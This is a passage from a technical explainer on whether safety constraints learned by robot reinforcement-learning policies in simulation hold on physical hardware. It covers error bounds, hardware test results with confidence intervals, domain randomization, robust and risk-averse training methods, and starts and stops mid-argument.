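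For the mismatch in movement, we can compare a run that follows the simulator for the first t steps and reality from then on with a run that switches one step later. Both runs reach step t in the same way and follow reality after the next transition, so they differ only in that transition. Let mₜ be the average total variation distance between the real and simulated transitions at step t. The expected costs of the two runs then differ by at most γᵗ⁺¹Mmₜ. The discount is γᵗ⁺¹ because the consequences begin at step t + 1.

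Moving the switch one step at a time gradually turns a fully real run into a fully simulated one. The differences add up to at most

M (γm₀ + γ²m₁ + γ³m₂ + …) = Mγε_T/(1 − γ)

Here ε_T = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗmₜ is the average mismatch per step, with later steps counting for less. Adding the part for the starting states gives the bound in the form that Tangri and Calliess use:

| C_real(π) − C_sim(π) | ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) · ( ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ) )

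The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the term for movement, once for how long the consequences of a wrong step can last and once for how many steps can go wrong. Similarly, for undiscounted episodes with a fixed length of H steps, the bound in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) is H² times the mismatch per step, so doubling the length quadruples the bound.

The table uses c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε₀ = 0, so the largest possible cost is 100. It gives the bound for three values of the mismatch, along with the tighter version from Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

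| Mismatch per step | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With a mismatch of 0.01, the standard bound is almost useless because the real and simulated costs can't differ by more than 100 anyway. For the bound to guarantee that the real cost is within about 1 of the simulated cost, the mismatch must be no more than 0.0001.

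Lobel and Parr get a smaller number because they assume the mismatch stays below the stated value in every state, and they track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap. If each step preserves at least 99% of the overlap, at least about 37% remains after 100 steps, whereas adding up the errors would leave none. Their bound is the tightest possible under their assumption about the mismatch. In a version of their example with costs instead of rewards, the simulated robot always stays upright, while the real one has a 1% chance of falling at each step and never gets up. If each step on the ground costs 1, the real cost is 49.7 and the simulated cost is 0.

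The version of the bound that uses an average mismatch allows a worse case, in which the simulator is right about every step except the first, when the real robot always falls and the simulated one never does. The first step has a weight of 1 − γ = 0.01 in the average, so ε_T is only 0.01, but the real cost is 99. A mismatch in rare states can matter in the same way. If a simulator is completely wrong during the 0.05% of discounted time that a robot spends recovering from trips, and perfect otherwise, ε_T is 0.0005 and the bound is about 5.

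### Small shifts can look like total mismatch

Total variation distance measures many physical errors poorly because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the simulator predicts that a robot will move exactly 40 mm and it always moves 41 mm, the distance is 1, the same as if it had moved a metre. Random noise reduces the distance by making the distributions overlap. But if each step has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the simulator must still predict the average movement to within about a quarter of a micrometre to keep the distance below 0.0001.

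Other bounds count a small shift as a small error. As and colleagues, for instance, use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) instead measures the error in an estimated description of the environment. If that error averages ε, the real cost is at most

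d + Lε

where L is a limit on how steeply the cost can rise with the error. If L were 20 per unit of friction and the friction estimate were off by 0.1, the policy could exceed its budget by at most 2. The difficulty is to find L, which can be very large when a cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a fixed line, as in a half-metre rule.

### When errors cancel or the robot corrects them

The bound gives the worst case, in which every mismatch makes the robot less safe than in simulation. In practice, some errors make it safer. Suppose the simulator underestimates the chance of a fall by 0.0002 per step on tiles and overestimates it by the same amount on carpet. If the robot spends equal time on both and a fall costs the same on either, the errors roughly cancel, although the bound still allows a difference of about 2. If the simulator overestimates the cost overall, the robot will be safer than in simulation,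 so the gap uses up the safety margin only when the simulator underestimates the cost, as Tangri and Calliess note.

The bound also covers the case where a single wrong step leaves the robot in danger for the rest of the run. Robots often recover sooner because the policy observes the new state and reacts. If a robot drifts 2 cm too close to a person, it can measure the distance again and steer away. Suppose the robot always recovers quickly enough that no wrong step can add more than 5 to the future cost. Then 5 replaces M = 100 in the movement part of the bound, and a mismatch of 0.01 gives a bound of about 5 instead of 99.

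*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a more capable kind of feedback, in which a policy with memory, trained across many simulators, can work out from its recent experience what kind of environment it is in. The paper assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Under this and its other conditions, the reward lost relative to the best policy for the real environment grows roughly with the square root of the episode's length or more slowly, so the loss on a task 100 times longer would be at most about 10 times as large. If the robot can't always recover, the loss can grow in proportion to the length.

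This result is encouraging for a robot that drifts off course, but less so for safety, because it concerns reward and assumes that one of the simulators matches reality exactly. Because of the recovery condition, it also does not cover many of the accidents that safety constraints are meant to prevent. For example, a drone can use feedback to correct for a gust in open air, but not to recover after hitting a wall and breaking a rotor.

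### Training to a stricter budget

An engineer can allow for simulator error by training to a smaller budget than the real one. If the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by at most m, then a policy that meets

C_sim(π) ≤ d − m

in simulation also meets C_real(π) ≤ d on the robot. With a budget of 3 and a mismatch of 0.0001 per step, the standard bound gives m = 0.99, so the training budget would be 2.01. With a mismatch of 0.001, m is 9.9 and the training budget would have to be negative, which no policy can meet.

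A stricter budget lowers the delivery robot's reward by two points per unit. With a budget of 3, the robot can use the fast policy in 20% of episodes and earns 84. With a budget of 2, it can use the fast policy in only 10% of episodes and earns 82. With a budget of 1, it must always be cautious and earns 80. Below 1, neither policy nor any mixture of them meets the budget.

This exchange rate is the Lagrange multiplier λ at the best policy, so training already provides an estimate of how much a slightly stricter budget will reduce reward. Fan and colleagues derive a local version of it from the directions in which small changes to the policy raise reward and cost. It applies only to small changes, and a large cut in the budget may reduce reward by much more per unit.

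A better estimate of the simulator's error allows a smaller margin, so the robot loses fewer points. If measurements on the robot show that the simulator underestimates cost by at most 10% of the simulated value, a training budget of 3/1.1, or about 2.73, is enough. The delivery robot then scores about 83.5, half a point less than it would without the margin. With the worst-case margin of 0.99, it would lose about two points.

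A stricter budget can also rule out every policy in simulation even though a safe one exists for the real robot. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (2021) analyses this for a learning method that builds its own simulation from experience. If ε is the allowed error, a policy that meets a budget of d − 2ε in that simulation is guaranteed to meet the real budget d. But a policy with a real cost just below d may have a simulated cost above d − 2ε. A policy is sure to pass in simulation if its real cost is at most d − 3ε. For example, with d = 3 and ε = 0.5, the training budget is 2, and a policy with a real cost of 1.5 is sure to meet it.

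Engineers may need to try several budgets, which normally means training a new policy for each. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent takes the budget as an input, so an operator can change it after training, within the range the agent was trained for. In their car navigation task, the same agent earned more reward as they raised the budget. Plotting reward against budget shows how much reward the agent loses with each reduction in the budget.

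Margins that researchers choose by trial can be far larger than those in these examples. Tangri and Calliess trained the starting policy to a simulated budget of 0.5 for HalfCheetah, where the real budget was 5, and to 1 for a navigation task, where it was 8. They chose each value from two candidates by running 64 episodes under the most adverse conditions in the stand-in for reality. They could hardly have derived these values from the total variation bound. Stronger motors move the robot to a slightly different state at almost every step, and without random noise, total variation treats even a slight difference as a complete mismatch. For later policies, they set the simulated budget equal to the real one and relied on a separate test before deployment.

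## What tests on physical robots have found

Researchers can tell whether a safety limit still holds on hardware only by counting the same kind of violation in the simulator and on the robot, and few have done so. Those who have usually ran each policy a few dozen times at most, so their results are better evidence of which limits tend to fail than of how often they fail.

### A humanoid walking towards a bin

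*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) tested six safety filters on a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 m tall. A simple controller steered the robot straight towards a target, ignoring obstacles, and the filters could override its velocity commands. One filter used a camera, one used lidar and one used both. The other three added a network that predicts the next observation, which made little difference on the robot.

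In simulation, the G1 walked through a 7 m by 6 m copy of the laboratory, which Li reconstructed from video. One or two bins stood near its path in 90% of episodes, and the rest had none. Li tested every filter on the physical robot in the same ten randomly drawn layouts, each with a bin directly in front of the robot. Li then fine-tuned the filters on 157 trajectories recorded on the robot and tested them again.

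The table gives the share of runs with a collision. The ranges are exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Filter | Simulation | Robot, before fine-tuning | Robot, after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 10 of 10 (69–100%) | not applicable |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 (44–97%) | 5 of 10 (19–81%) |
| Lidar | 20% | 3 of 10 (7–65%) | 1 of 10 (0–45%) |
| Camera and lidar | 18% | 2 of 10 (3–56%) | 1 of 10 (0–45%) |

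An interval covers the true collision rates that fit the count reasonably well. For 8 collisions in 10 runs, its lower end is 44%, because a robot with that true rate would collide eight or more times in only 2.5% of 10-run tests.

The camera filter seems to perform much worse on the robot than in simulation. Its interval excludes the simulated collision rate of 30%, and at that rate eight or more collisions would happen in about one test in 600. The intervals for the other two filters include their simulated rates, so the tests detected no change. This is weak evidence that their rates stayed the same, since the lidar filter's true rate could be as high as 65%.

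However, the simulated and real layouts differed. Without a filter, the robot collided in 49% of simulated runs and in every real one, so a filter that worked equally well in both settings would still collide more often on the robot. A rough correction is to compare each filter's collision rate with the rate without a filter in the same setting. In simulation, the camera filter cut collisions by 39%, from 49% to 30%. The same cut on the robot would leave about 6 collisions in 10 runs, and a filter with that rate would have 8 or more collisions in 10 runs about 19% of the time. The harder layouts could therefore explain the whole increase. The lidar filter cut collisions by 59% in simulation and 70% on the robot, and the combined filter cut them by 63% and 80%.

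Comparisons on the robot are more reliable because every filter faced the same ten layouts. The camera filter had 8 collisions and the combined filter had 2. If they were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time by Fisher's exact test, which treats the runs as independent, so the difference is probably real. The 8 to 3 difference between camera and lidar would occur about 7% of the time, which is weak evidence at best. Both filters with lidar clearly beat having no filter. The camera filter before fine-tuning did not clearly do so, since the difference between 8 and 10 collisions could easily be luck.

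No single filter's improvement after fine-tuning passes the same test. But collisions fell for all six filters, from a total of 25 in 60 runs to 13. This is better evidence that fine-tuning helped, although the 60 runs are not independent because layouts were repeated.

Li also recorded how often the filters replaced commands. The camera filter replaced 23% of them in simulation and 49% on the robot, which still collided in eight runs. A bin was always in the way in the robot tests, so more interventions are to be expected. The filter may have reacted too late or steered the wrong way, since it intervened too often to have simply failed to detect the bins.

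Counting collisions is also a less strict test than the limit the filters had learned. Their safety signal turned negative whenever the robot came within 1 m of an obstacle. The robot typically broke this limit even in simulation, where its average closest approach was between 0.69 and 0.84 m for every filter, measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the bin. On the physical robot before fine-tuning, the average was between 0.41 and 0.60 m.

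Some of the simulated figures may be slightly wrong. The thesis defines success as reaching every target without a collision, but the unfiltered robot's success and collision rates add up to 104%.

### A drone flying between cylinders

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to fly among four vertical cylinders, each 0.7 m in radius. The policy received the exact positions of the cylinders, and motion-capture cameras helped track the physical drone. The tests therefore measure errors in how the drone moves but not in how it detects obstacles.

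The constraint limits a smooth approximation of the highest cost at any moment in a flight, rather than the total cost over the flight. This measure separated flights that hit something from flights that didn't more accurately than total cost did, scoring 0.998 compared with 0.697 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The team then ran the policy unchanged in Gazebo, a second simulator with more detailed dynamics and a separate flight controller, and on a physical drone.

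| | Training simulator | Gazebo | Physical drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Average worst-moment cost | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Mean deepest intrusion into a cylinder | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | none |

The deepest intrusion in Gazebo was 97.1 mm and the average over all 100 flights was 18.8 mm, so at least 20 flights entered a cylinder. The ten real flights repeated ten of the Gazebo cases, and none entered a cylinder. Ten clean flights are compatible with a true intrusion rate as high as 31%, so they don't show that the physical drone was safer than Gazebo predicted. On a separate real course of 12 legs, with corridors as narrow as 1.01 m, the drone flew 11 legs cleanly and cut 8 cm into an obstacle on the other.

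These distances are measured from the drone's centre of mass, so a drone whose centre passes 5 cm outside a cylinder counts as clear, although its rotors would have struck a solid one. The policy was avoiding virtual cylinders, and the physical obstacles only stood in for them.

The policy was trained with a limit of 0.35 on the worst-moment cost, which is the cost of a single step at a clearance of about 26 cm. The average worst-moment cost exceeded this limit in all three settings, including the simulator used for training, possibly because the test routes were harder than the training routes. Moving to Gazebo raised the cost by another 0.19.

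The policy also left little safety margin. In 5% of 10,240 simulated flights, it came within 1.8 cm of a cylinder's surface or went inside the cylinder. An older method with a fixed penalty for collisions stayed at least 66.5 cm away in 95% of the same flights and always reached its goal, though it flew less efficiently. Tan and colleagues present their policy as less conservative, and in more crowded simulated scenes it reached 99.0% of its goals, compared with 58.3% for the older method. They did not fly the older method on the physical drone, so its wider clearance is untested there.

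### Joint limits on legged robots

*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2023) compared five families of algorithms for training under constraints. The first tests simulated ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, on flat ground with a joint speed limit of 6 radians per second. A policy trained without the limit broke it 533 times per episode. The best constrained algorithm, N-P3O, broke it 0.49 times per episode and received about 3% less reward. N-P3O rescales the reward and the measure of violations to similar sizes, then subtracts a penalty for violations. The rescaling reduces the trial and error needed to choose the penalty's weight. With the same weight but no rescaling, the policy broke the limit 62 times per episode.

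The first comparison was an easy one, because the unconstrained policy was not trained to stay within the limit. For the hardware tests, on a four-legged robot with wheels for feet, the researchers used a stronger baseline, an ordinary policy whose reward already subtracted points for exceeding the limits. They also set the limits well below the motors' maximums, at 6 radians per second instead of about 8, and 75 newton metres of torque instead of about 100.

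Both policies broke limits on the robot. When the robot crossed a block 20 cm high under the constrained policy, it slowed down before stepping off. Joint speed exceeded its limit in two short peaks, and torque stayed within its limit. Under the ordinary policy, the robot sped up instead and broke the limits far more, both when its front wheels hit the block and when its front legs dropped off it. When walking sideways, the robot took longer, slower strides under the constrained policy. It broke the joint speed limit less often and followed the commanded speed slightly better than under the ordinary policy.

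These results suggest that explicit constraints reduce violations on hardware but don't eliminate them. The size of the reduction is unclear because Lee and colleagues plot the runs but don't give the number of trials or count the violations. The increase in violations from simulation to hardware is also unknown, because the simulated counts come from a different robot on flat ground.

The published version of the study, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), used three robot models and credits physical constraints with successful transfer and fewer operational errors. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trained a small four-legged robot to climb, leap and crawl, describes constraints as crucial for safe transfer and easier to tune than penalties. But a constraint in training isn't always enough. In the race car and Go1 trials by As and colleagues,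 some constrained policies met the limit only in simulation.

### Robot arms

Limits on an arm's speed may transfer less well than limits on where it moves. In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) trained two policies for a UR5 industrial arm to grasp a cube. One had an ordinary reward, and the other was also penalized for collisions, excessive joint speed, and hitting anything at more than 250 mm/s, a threshold from an industrial safety standard.

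In simulation, the safety-trained policy hit things at 0.23 m/s, about half the ordinary policy's 0.44 m/s, and the two broke the joint speed limit equally often. On the physical arm, the safety-trained policy hit things faster than the ordinary one.

| Measured on the physical arm | Ordinary policy | Safety-trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed violations per run, no obstacle | 0.20 | 1.05 |
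| Collision force, no obstacle | 34.9 N | 37.1 N |
| Speed violations per run, with obstacle | 0.26 | 2.05 |
| Collision force, with obstacle | 24.1 N | 32.0 N |
| Collisions with the obstacle per run | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The safety-trained policy's learned obstacle avoidance carried over to the physical robot, but its advantage in speed and force did not. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the simulator's physics engine is the cause, since its contact calculations affect both quantities. The policy also attempted more grasps, which gave it more chances to hit something.

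According to the paper's summary, the new method's rate of success without violations on the physical arm was 2.5 percentage points higher. With about 20 runs per policy in each scenario, that difference amounts to one extra safe grasp. The summary doesn't mention the rise in speed violations.

*OopsieVerse* (2026) found a much larger benefit. Its simulator tracks damage to objects, and the researchers trained one policy with this information and one without. Each policy then controlled a Franka arm for ten trials of shelving a cereal box and ten of pouring water. Unsafe behavior, such as toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop, occurred in 15% of trials with the damage-aware policy and 75% with the other. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3–38% and 51–91%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. The two policies completed their tasks about equally often, so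 a test of task success alone would have missed the difference. The physical arm could not measure damage, so the safety scores are based on visible outcomes such as breakages and spills.

These two studies compare policies with each other on hardware. Testing whether a simulated violation rate predicts the real one requires matching tests across several tasks. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested large pretrained models that control arms from images and instructions. A monitoring program checked every simulated run against written rules, such as not spilling or tipping anything, and the team applied the same rules to runs on a physical Franka arm. They compared 12 matched conditions, running each 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the arm. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for rule violations.

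Both correlations are uncertain because they rest on only 12 points. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.70 to 0.97 for success and −0.51 to 0.63 for violations, so the difference between them still looks real, though part of it may come from noise. A violation rate of 20% measured over 30 runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which would hide a correlation if the true rates were all similar. The scenes also matched only approximately. Even so, the policies kept their safety ranking on the real arm, so a simulator could help an engineer choose the safer of two policies even if it gives a poor estimate of how often either will break a rule.

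Peng and colleagues also show that a policy can look safe because it fails at its task. In simulation, models without training on their tasks seemed to behave safely in 78–83% of runs, largely because they often didn't touch anything. When they did engage with an object, they broke a rule in 30–54% of runs. The same could happen in transfer, where a policy that works too badly on hardware to reach the object will have few violations.

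### Robots with extra protection

Hardware trials often test a policy together with the safeguards engineers have added to protect the robot. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams programmed simulated Kuka arms, mostly with some form of learning. The organisers gave penalty points for leaving the table area or exceeding joint limits, then ran the three best entries on physical arms.

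Every team played considerably worse on the physical robots. Movements that were reasonable in simulation could become unsafe because of a delay of about 40 ms that was absent from training. The organisers therefore placed an extra safety layer between each policy and the arm and tuned parameters by hand. With these changes, the arms played two full games, so the protected systems worked, but it is unknown how often the policies alone would have broken a limit.

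In the simulated rounds, teams that enforced limits through engineered components, such as explicit calculations of joint positions, complied better than teams that relied on penalties during training. This suggests that entries relying on penalties were more at risk. The organisers warn that policies trained with penalties can meet the limits in familiar situations and "fail catastrophically" in unfamiliar ones.

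Engineers also remove dangerous behaviour before the final trials. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a care robot that learned to move a load from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, so some policies learned to push hard against it for support, which would have tipped a real one over. The researchers enlarged the chair's collision shape in the simulator, and the robot then stayed clear of the real chair. The final trials alone do not show that transfer had nearly failed in this way.

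### Claims of clean transfer

Claims of zero-shot transfer often rest on task success alone. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Figure AI says that its simulation-trained walking policy transfers zero-shot and is robust to pushes and changes in friction. A video shows ten Figure 02 humanoids walking with the same network. In the announcement, Figure AI doesn't report the number of trials, falls or collisions, or whether any joint exceeded a limit. The video is good evidence that the policy can handle differences between copies of a robot, but it doesn't show whether safety constraints held. Figure AI notes that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

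*Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety because it reports force. An arm trained in simulation pulled a star-shaped peg out of its hole in all 20 trials, with an average peak force of 25.65 N. The average doesn't show whether any single pull exceeded a limit. Twenty successes are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 17%.

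A reported safety rate may not measure accidents. The wheeled robot tested by He et al. collided more often in reality than in simulation, but its "safety rate" was nearly the same, at 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the robot. This rate is the share of tested states in which every action the policy might choose, given a limited sensor error, stays within set margins. It is based on the network's commands, so the robot can hit a pillar without lowering the rate if a wheel slips or the brakes respond late.

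### What studies seldom report

Studies often don't report the number of trials, and those that do often ran too few. Researchers would need about 290 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 20% to 30%. He and colleagues ran 500 on their robot, enough to place its real collision rate between about 6% and 11%. Running that many trials is hard with a humanoid that may fall over after a collision, which is a good reason to publish the uncertainty interval along with the rate.

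Studies also often leave out how severe the violations were. Tan and colleagues give the depth of each kind of intrusion and Abbas and colleagues give collision forces, but most of the others count only whether a violation occurred. The threshold for counting a violation can also differ between the simulator and the physical robot. In Li's simulator, any contact above 0.1 N, about the weight of a 10 g object, counted as a collision on most parts of the body. An observer watching the physical robot could easily miss a touch that light, which would make the collision rate recorded on the physical robot too low.

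It also matters which quantity researchers match between simulation and the robot. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, argues that transfer should be judged on safety evidence as well as performance. It warns that a policy may still place objects accurately while exceeding force limits, or that a safety mechanism may still work but intervene too late. To detect these failures, researchers have to log force or intervention time both in simulation and on the robot.

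The easiest improvement is probably to rebuild the real layouts in the simulator and run the same policy on both. Where an exact copy is impractical, researchers can at least run an unprotected controller in each setting, as Li did. Without those ten extra trials on the robot, readers could not tell that the real layouts were harder than the simulated ones.

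## Training across varied simulators and penalising uncertainty

The most common remedy for simulator error is domain randomization, in which engineers train the policy across many simulators that differ in friction, mass, motor strength or lighting. If the physical robot behaves like one of these simulators, the policy has already trained under similar conditions.

Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Engineers build one simulator and calibrate it to resemble the real system. They then choose which settings to vary and how widely. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a random value for every varied setting and runs the policy in the resulting simulator. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over all the draws. Engineers then run the finished policy on the robot, often with no real-world training. OpenAI trained a robot hand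 to manipulate objects this way in 2018, varying friction coefficients and the objects' appearance.

The braking robot's policy learned to brake from 2 m/s only 0.25 m before an obstacle because every simulated floor had a friction coefficient of 0.8. If training instead varies the coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8, that policy crashes on almost every floor, so the robot learns to brake earlier. A policy that brakes 0.51 m before the obstacle stops in time on all of them. It will also stop in time on any real floor in that range, so the engineer doesn't need to measure the floor's friction.

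A policy with memory can do better still, because it can brake lightly early on, observe how quickly the robot slows, and choose a braking point to suit the floor. Chen and colleagues found that memory matters a great deal in theory. If the set contains a limited number of clearly different simulators, and one of them matches reality, the reward lost by not knowing which one is real grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of the episode's length.

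### What the average hides

That result concerns reward. To add a safety constraint, the obvious step is to average the cost over simulators too. Write ξ for the settings of one simulator. The problem becomes

maximise E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ] subject to E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] ≤ d

Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 0 in 90 of 100 simulators and 50 in the other ten. Its average cost is 5, so it meets a budget of 5. But if an engineer runs the policy on a single robot that behaves like one of the ten bad simulators, its expected cost is 50, ten times the budget, and running more episodes doesn't lower it. A company with 100 robots that varied in the same way would meet the budget on average, but people working beside the ten bad robots would still face the higher risk.

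Training alone can produce this pattern. Suppose the braking robot earns more reward the later it brakes, has no memory, and may collide in at most 5% of episodes. If the friction coefficient in training is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, the best policy brakes about 0.49 m before the obstacle, which prevents a collision unless the coefficient is below 0.42. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.4, the robot hits the obstacle every time, at about 0.4 m/s.

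Varying the settings more widely doesn't necessarily help, because a wider range usually adds mild simulators as well as harsh ones. As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting, which controls how fast their simulated race car can go, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still exceeded the limit in the test simulator. The researchers accept that a wider range could improve safety on some problems, but argue that it can't be relied on.

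### Unsafe even when every simulator is nearly right

A three-state example from As and colleagues shows that averaging can be harmful even when every simulator is close to reality. The robot begins in a start state and chooses action A or action B. Either action takes it at random to state 1 or state 2, where it stays forever. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and state 2 gives neither.

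In every simulator, action A leads to state 1 with probability ½ + ε, and action B does so with probability ½. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. The budget is (½ + ε)γ/(1 − γ). The table uses γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, so the budget is 50.49.

| Action | Chance of state 1, simulated | Expected cost, simulated | Chance of state 1, real | Expected cost, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
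| A | 51% | 50.49 | 52% | 51.48 |
| B | 50% | 49.50 | 51% | 50.49 |

Training selects action A because it has a higher reward than action B and exactly meets the budget in simulation. On the real system, B would have been safe, but A exceeds the budget, so any policy that sometimes picks A is unsafe.

Even with very accurate simulators, training still selects A, and A still breaks the real limit, for any ε above zero (up to ¼). This happens because the simulators all err in the same direction and training uses up the whole budget. How often training draws each simulator makes no difference, since the simulators in this example are identical.

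The violation shrinks as the simulators improve. The excess cost is 99ε, which is only about 0.1 when ε = 0.001. The example proves that accurate simulators can't guarantee a constraint by themselves, but it doesn't show that small errors cause large violations.

### Guarding against the worst case

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every way the robot and its surroundings might plausibly move, and solves

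maximise min over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π)

subject to max over P in 𝒫 of C_P(π) ≤ d

The policy with a cost of 50 in ten of the 100 simulators now violates the constraint, because its cost must be at most 5 in every simulator. If the physical robot's dynamics are in the set, any policy that satisfies the constraint is safe on the robot.

Such a policy is hard to find. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the mathematics, describes the version of the problem without cost constraints as a game in which the designer chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the dynamics under which it performs worst. Every time training changes the policy, the worst dynamics may change too, so the algorithm has to search for them again. *ADARL* (2025) notes that this search becomes much harder and takes more computation when the set of possible dynamics is continuous, as it is when friction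 can take any value in a range.

A cost constraint makes this harder because the dynamics that produce the highest cost may not be those that produce the lowest reward, as As and colleagues point out. A floor with good grip might let a robot reach a high speed and hit things hard, while a slippery one might keep it from reaching its goal. The algorithm then has to track both worst cases at once. The usual Lagrangian method may also fail because it depends on strong duality, which means that subtracting the cost from the reward with the right weight gives the same best value as imposing the limit directly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) does not need strong duality, but assumes that another procedure can compute the worst-case values.

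To make the search manageable, researchers commonly assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the dynamics separately in each state. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this assumption throughout. The assumption splits the problem into smaller ones, but it also allows combinations of dynamics that no real robot has. For example, a robot's motors could be 20% too strong whenever it speeds up towards an obstacle and 20% too weak whenever it brakes. A policy that is safe under such dynamics will be slower than any real robot requires.

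Worst-case training can be overcautious even without this assumption. A single simulator with implausibly low friction can determine how the robot drives on every floor, and if no policy is safe in that simulator, the problem has no solution.

### Weighting bad outcomes more heavily

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, a less demanding option between the average and the worst case. RAMU gives bad outcomes extra weight without searching for the worst one, and it needs only one simulator.

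For each recorded step, RAMU generates five alternative next states by stretching or shrinking the change in every part of the state by up to 20%. If the robot moved 40 mm towards a person, the alternatives fall between 32 and 48 mm. RAMU estimates the future cost from each alternative, ranks the five estimates and takes a weighted average. In the weighting that Queeney and Benosman used, the highest cost estimate counts for about 46% and the lowest for about 6%, compared with 20% each in a plain average. RAMU treats reward the same way, but gives the most weight to the lowest estimate.

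Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to guarding against an adversary who can change how likely each alternative is, within limits set by the weighting. But the adversary can't introduce an outcome that the stretching never produces. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the protection depends on which perturbations the designer chooses.

RAMU was tested on five simulated tasks, in simulators with altered physical settings. The table shows how often the trained policies met the safety limit, and their average safety cost relative to policies from ordinary constrained training.

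| Training method | Met the limit | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, same setting as in the tests | 76% | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, a different setting | 55% | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 0.67 |
| RAMU with extra weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 0.51 |
| An adversary that sometimes takes over the robot's actions | 82% | 0.48 |

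Domain randomization helped a lot when engineers varied the setting that later changed, but hardly at all otherwise. This seriously limits its use for transfer, because engineers often don't know which setting is wrong. Most of RAMU's gain came from the perturbations, which raised the success rate from 51% to 74%. Putting extra weight on bad outcomes added six points. Even the best method broke the limit in nearly a fifth of cases.

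### Training with disturbed actions

Another way to prepare for unknown dynamics is to interfere with the robot's actions during training. A policy that stays safe when something keeps nudging its steering may also stay safe when the tyres grip differently. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) uses this method to train a "guide", a policy that explores safely without any particular task. The guide then supervises a second policy, the student, as it learns a task under new dynamics. The student acts until it incurs a cost, when the guide takes over.

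Zubia and colleagues prove that, for some radius δ, a guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the training simulator is also safe under all the new dynamics. The theorem requires that the new dynamics vary only within bounds, that the training budget is no larger than the real one, and that the guide can observe everything relevant to safety. However, δ is the distance from the training simulator to the furthest of the new dynamics, which is unknown during training. There is also no general formula for how much disturbance produces a given δ, so they chose the amount by experiment.

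They tested the guides in simulation on a small robot driving among hazards, with 64 combinations of mass and friction between 50% and 150% of the training values. In the simplest task, with a budget of 5, a guide trained without disturbances had a cost of 805 under the worst combination. Only two guides, both trained with random action noise, stayed within budget under every combination, with worst-case costs of 2.3 and 3.2. In the two harder tasks, with budgets of 8 and 25, the lowest worst-case costs were 91.3 and 89.7.

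More noise wasn't reliably better. In the simplest task, the worst-case cost was 874 for a guide trained with less noise and 134 for one trained with more, but Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of guides and warn against comparing noise levels on that basis. They also found that a safe guide isn't always useful for training a student. For example, a policy that does nothing is safe under almost any dynamics, but a student learns nothing from it. In a favourable case, a guide trained with noise kept its student within the cost budget from the start, even with 50% more mass and half the friction.

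### Charging for uncertainty

As and colleagues designed SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) so that engineers could keep their existing training programs, having noticed that methods from robust optimisation usually require large changes to them. SPiDR changes only the cost, adding a penalty when the policy enters states where the simulators' predictions differ.

The argument begins with a limit on the real cost. Let W_ξ(s, a) be the Wasserstein distance between the next state in simulator ξ and the next state in reality, after action a in state s. If the simulator predicts a movement of exactly 40 mm and the robot always moves 41 mm, this distance is 1 mm. Let L_C be the most that the real expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. Then

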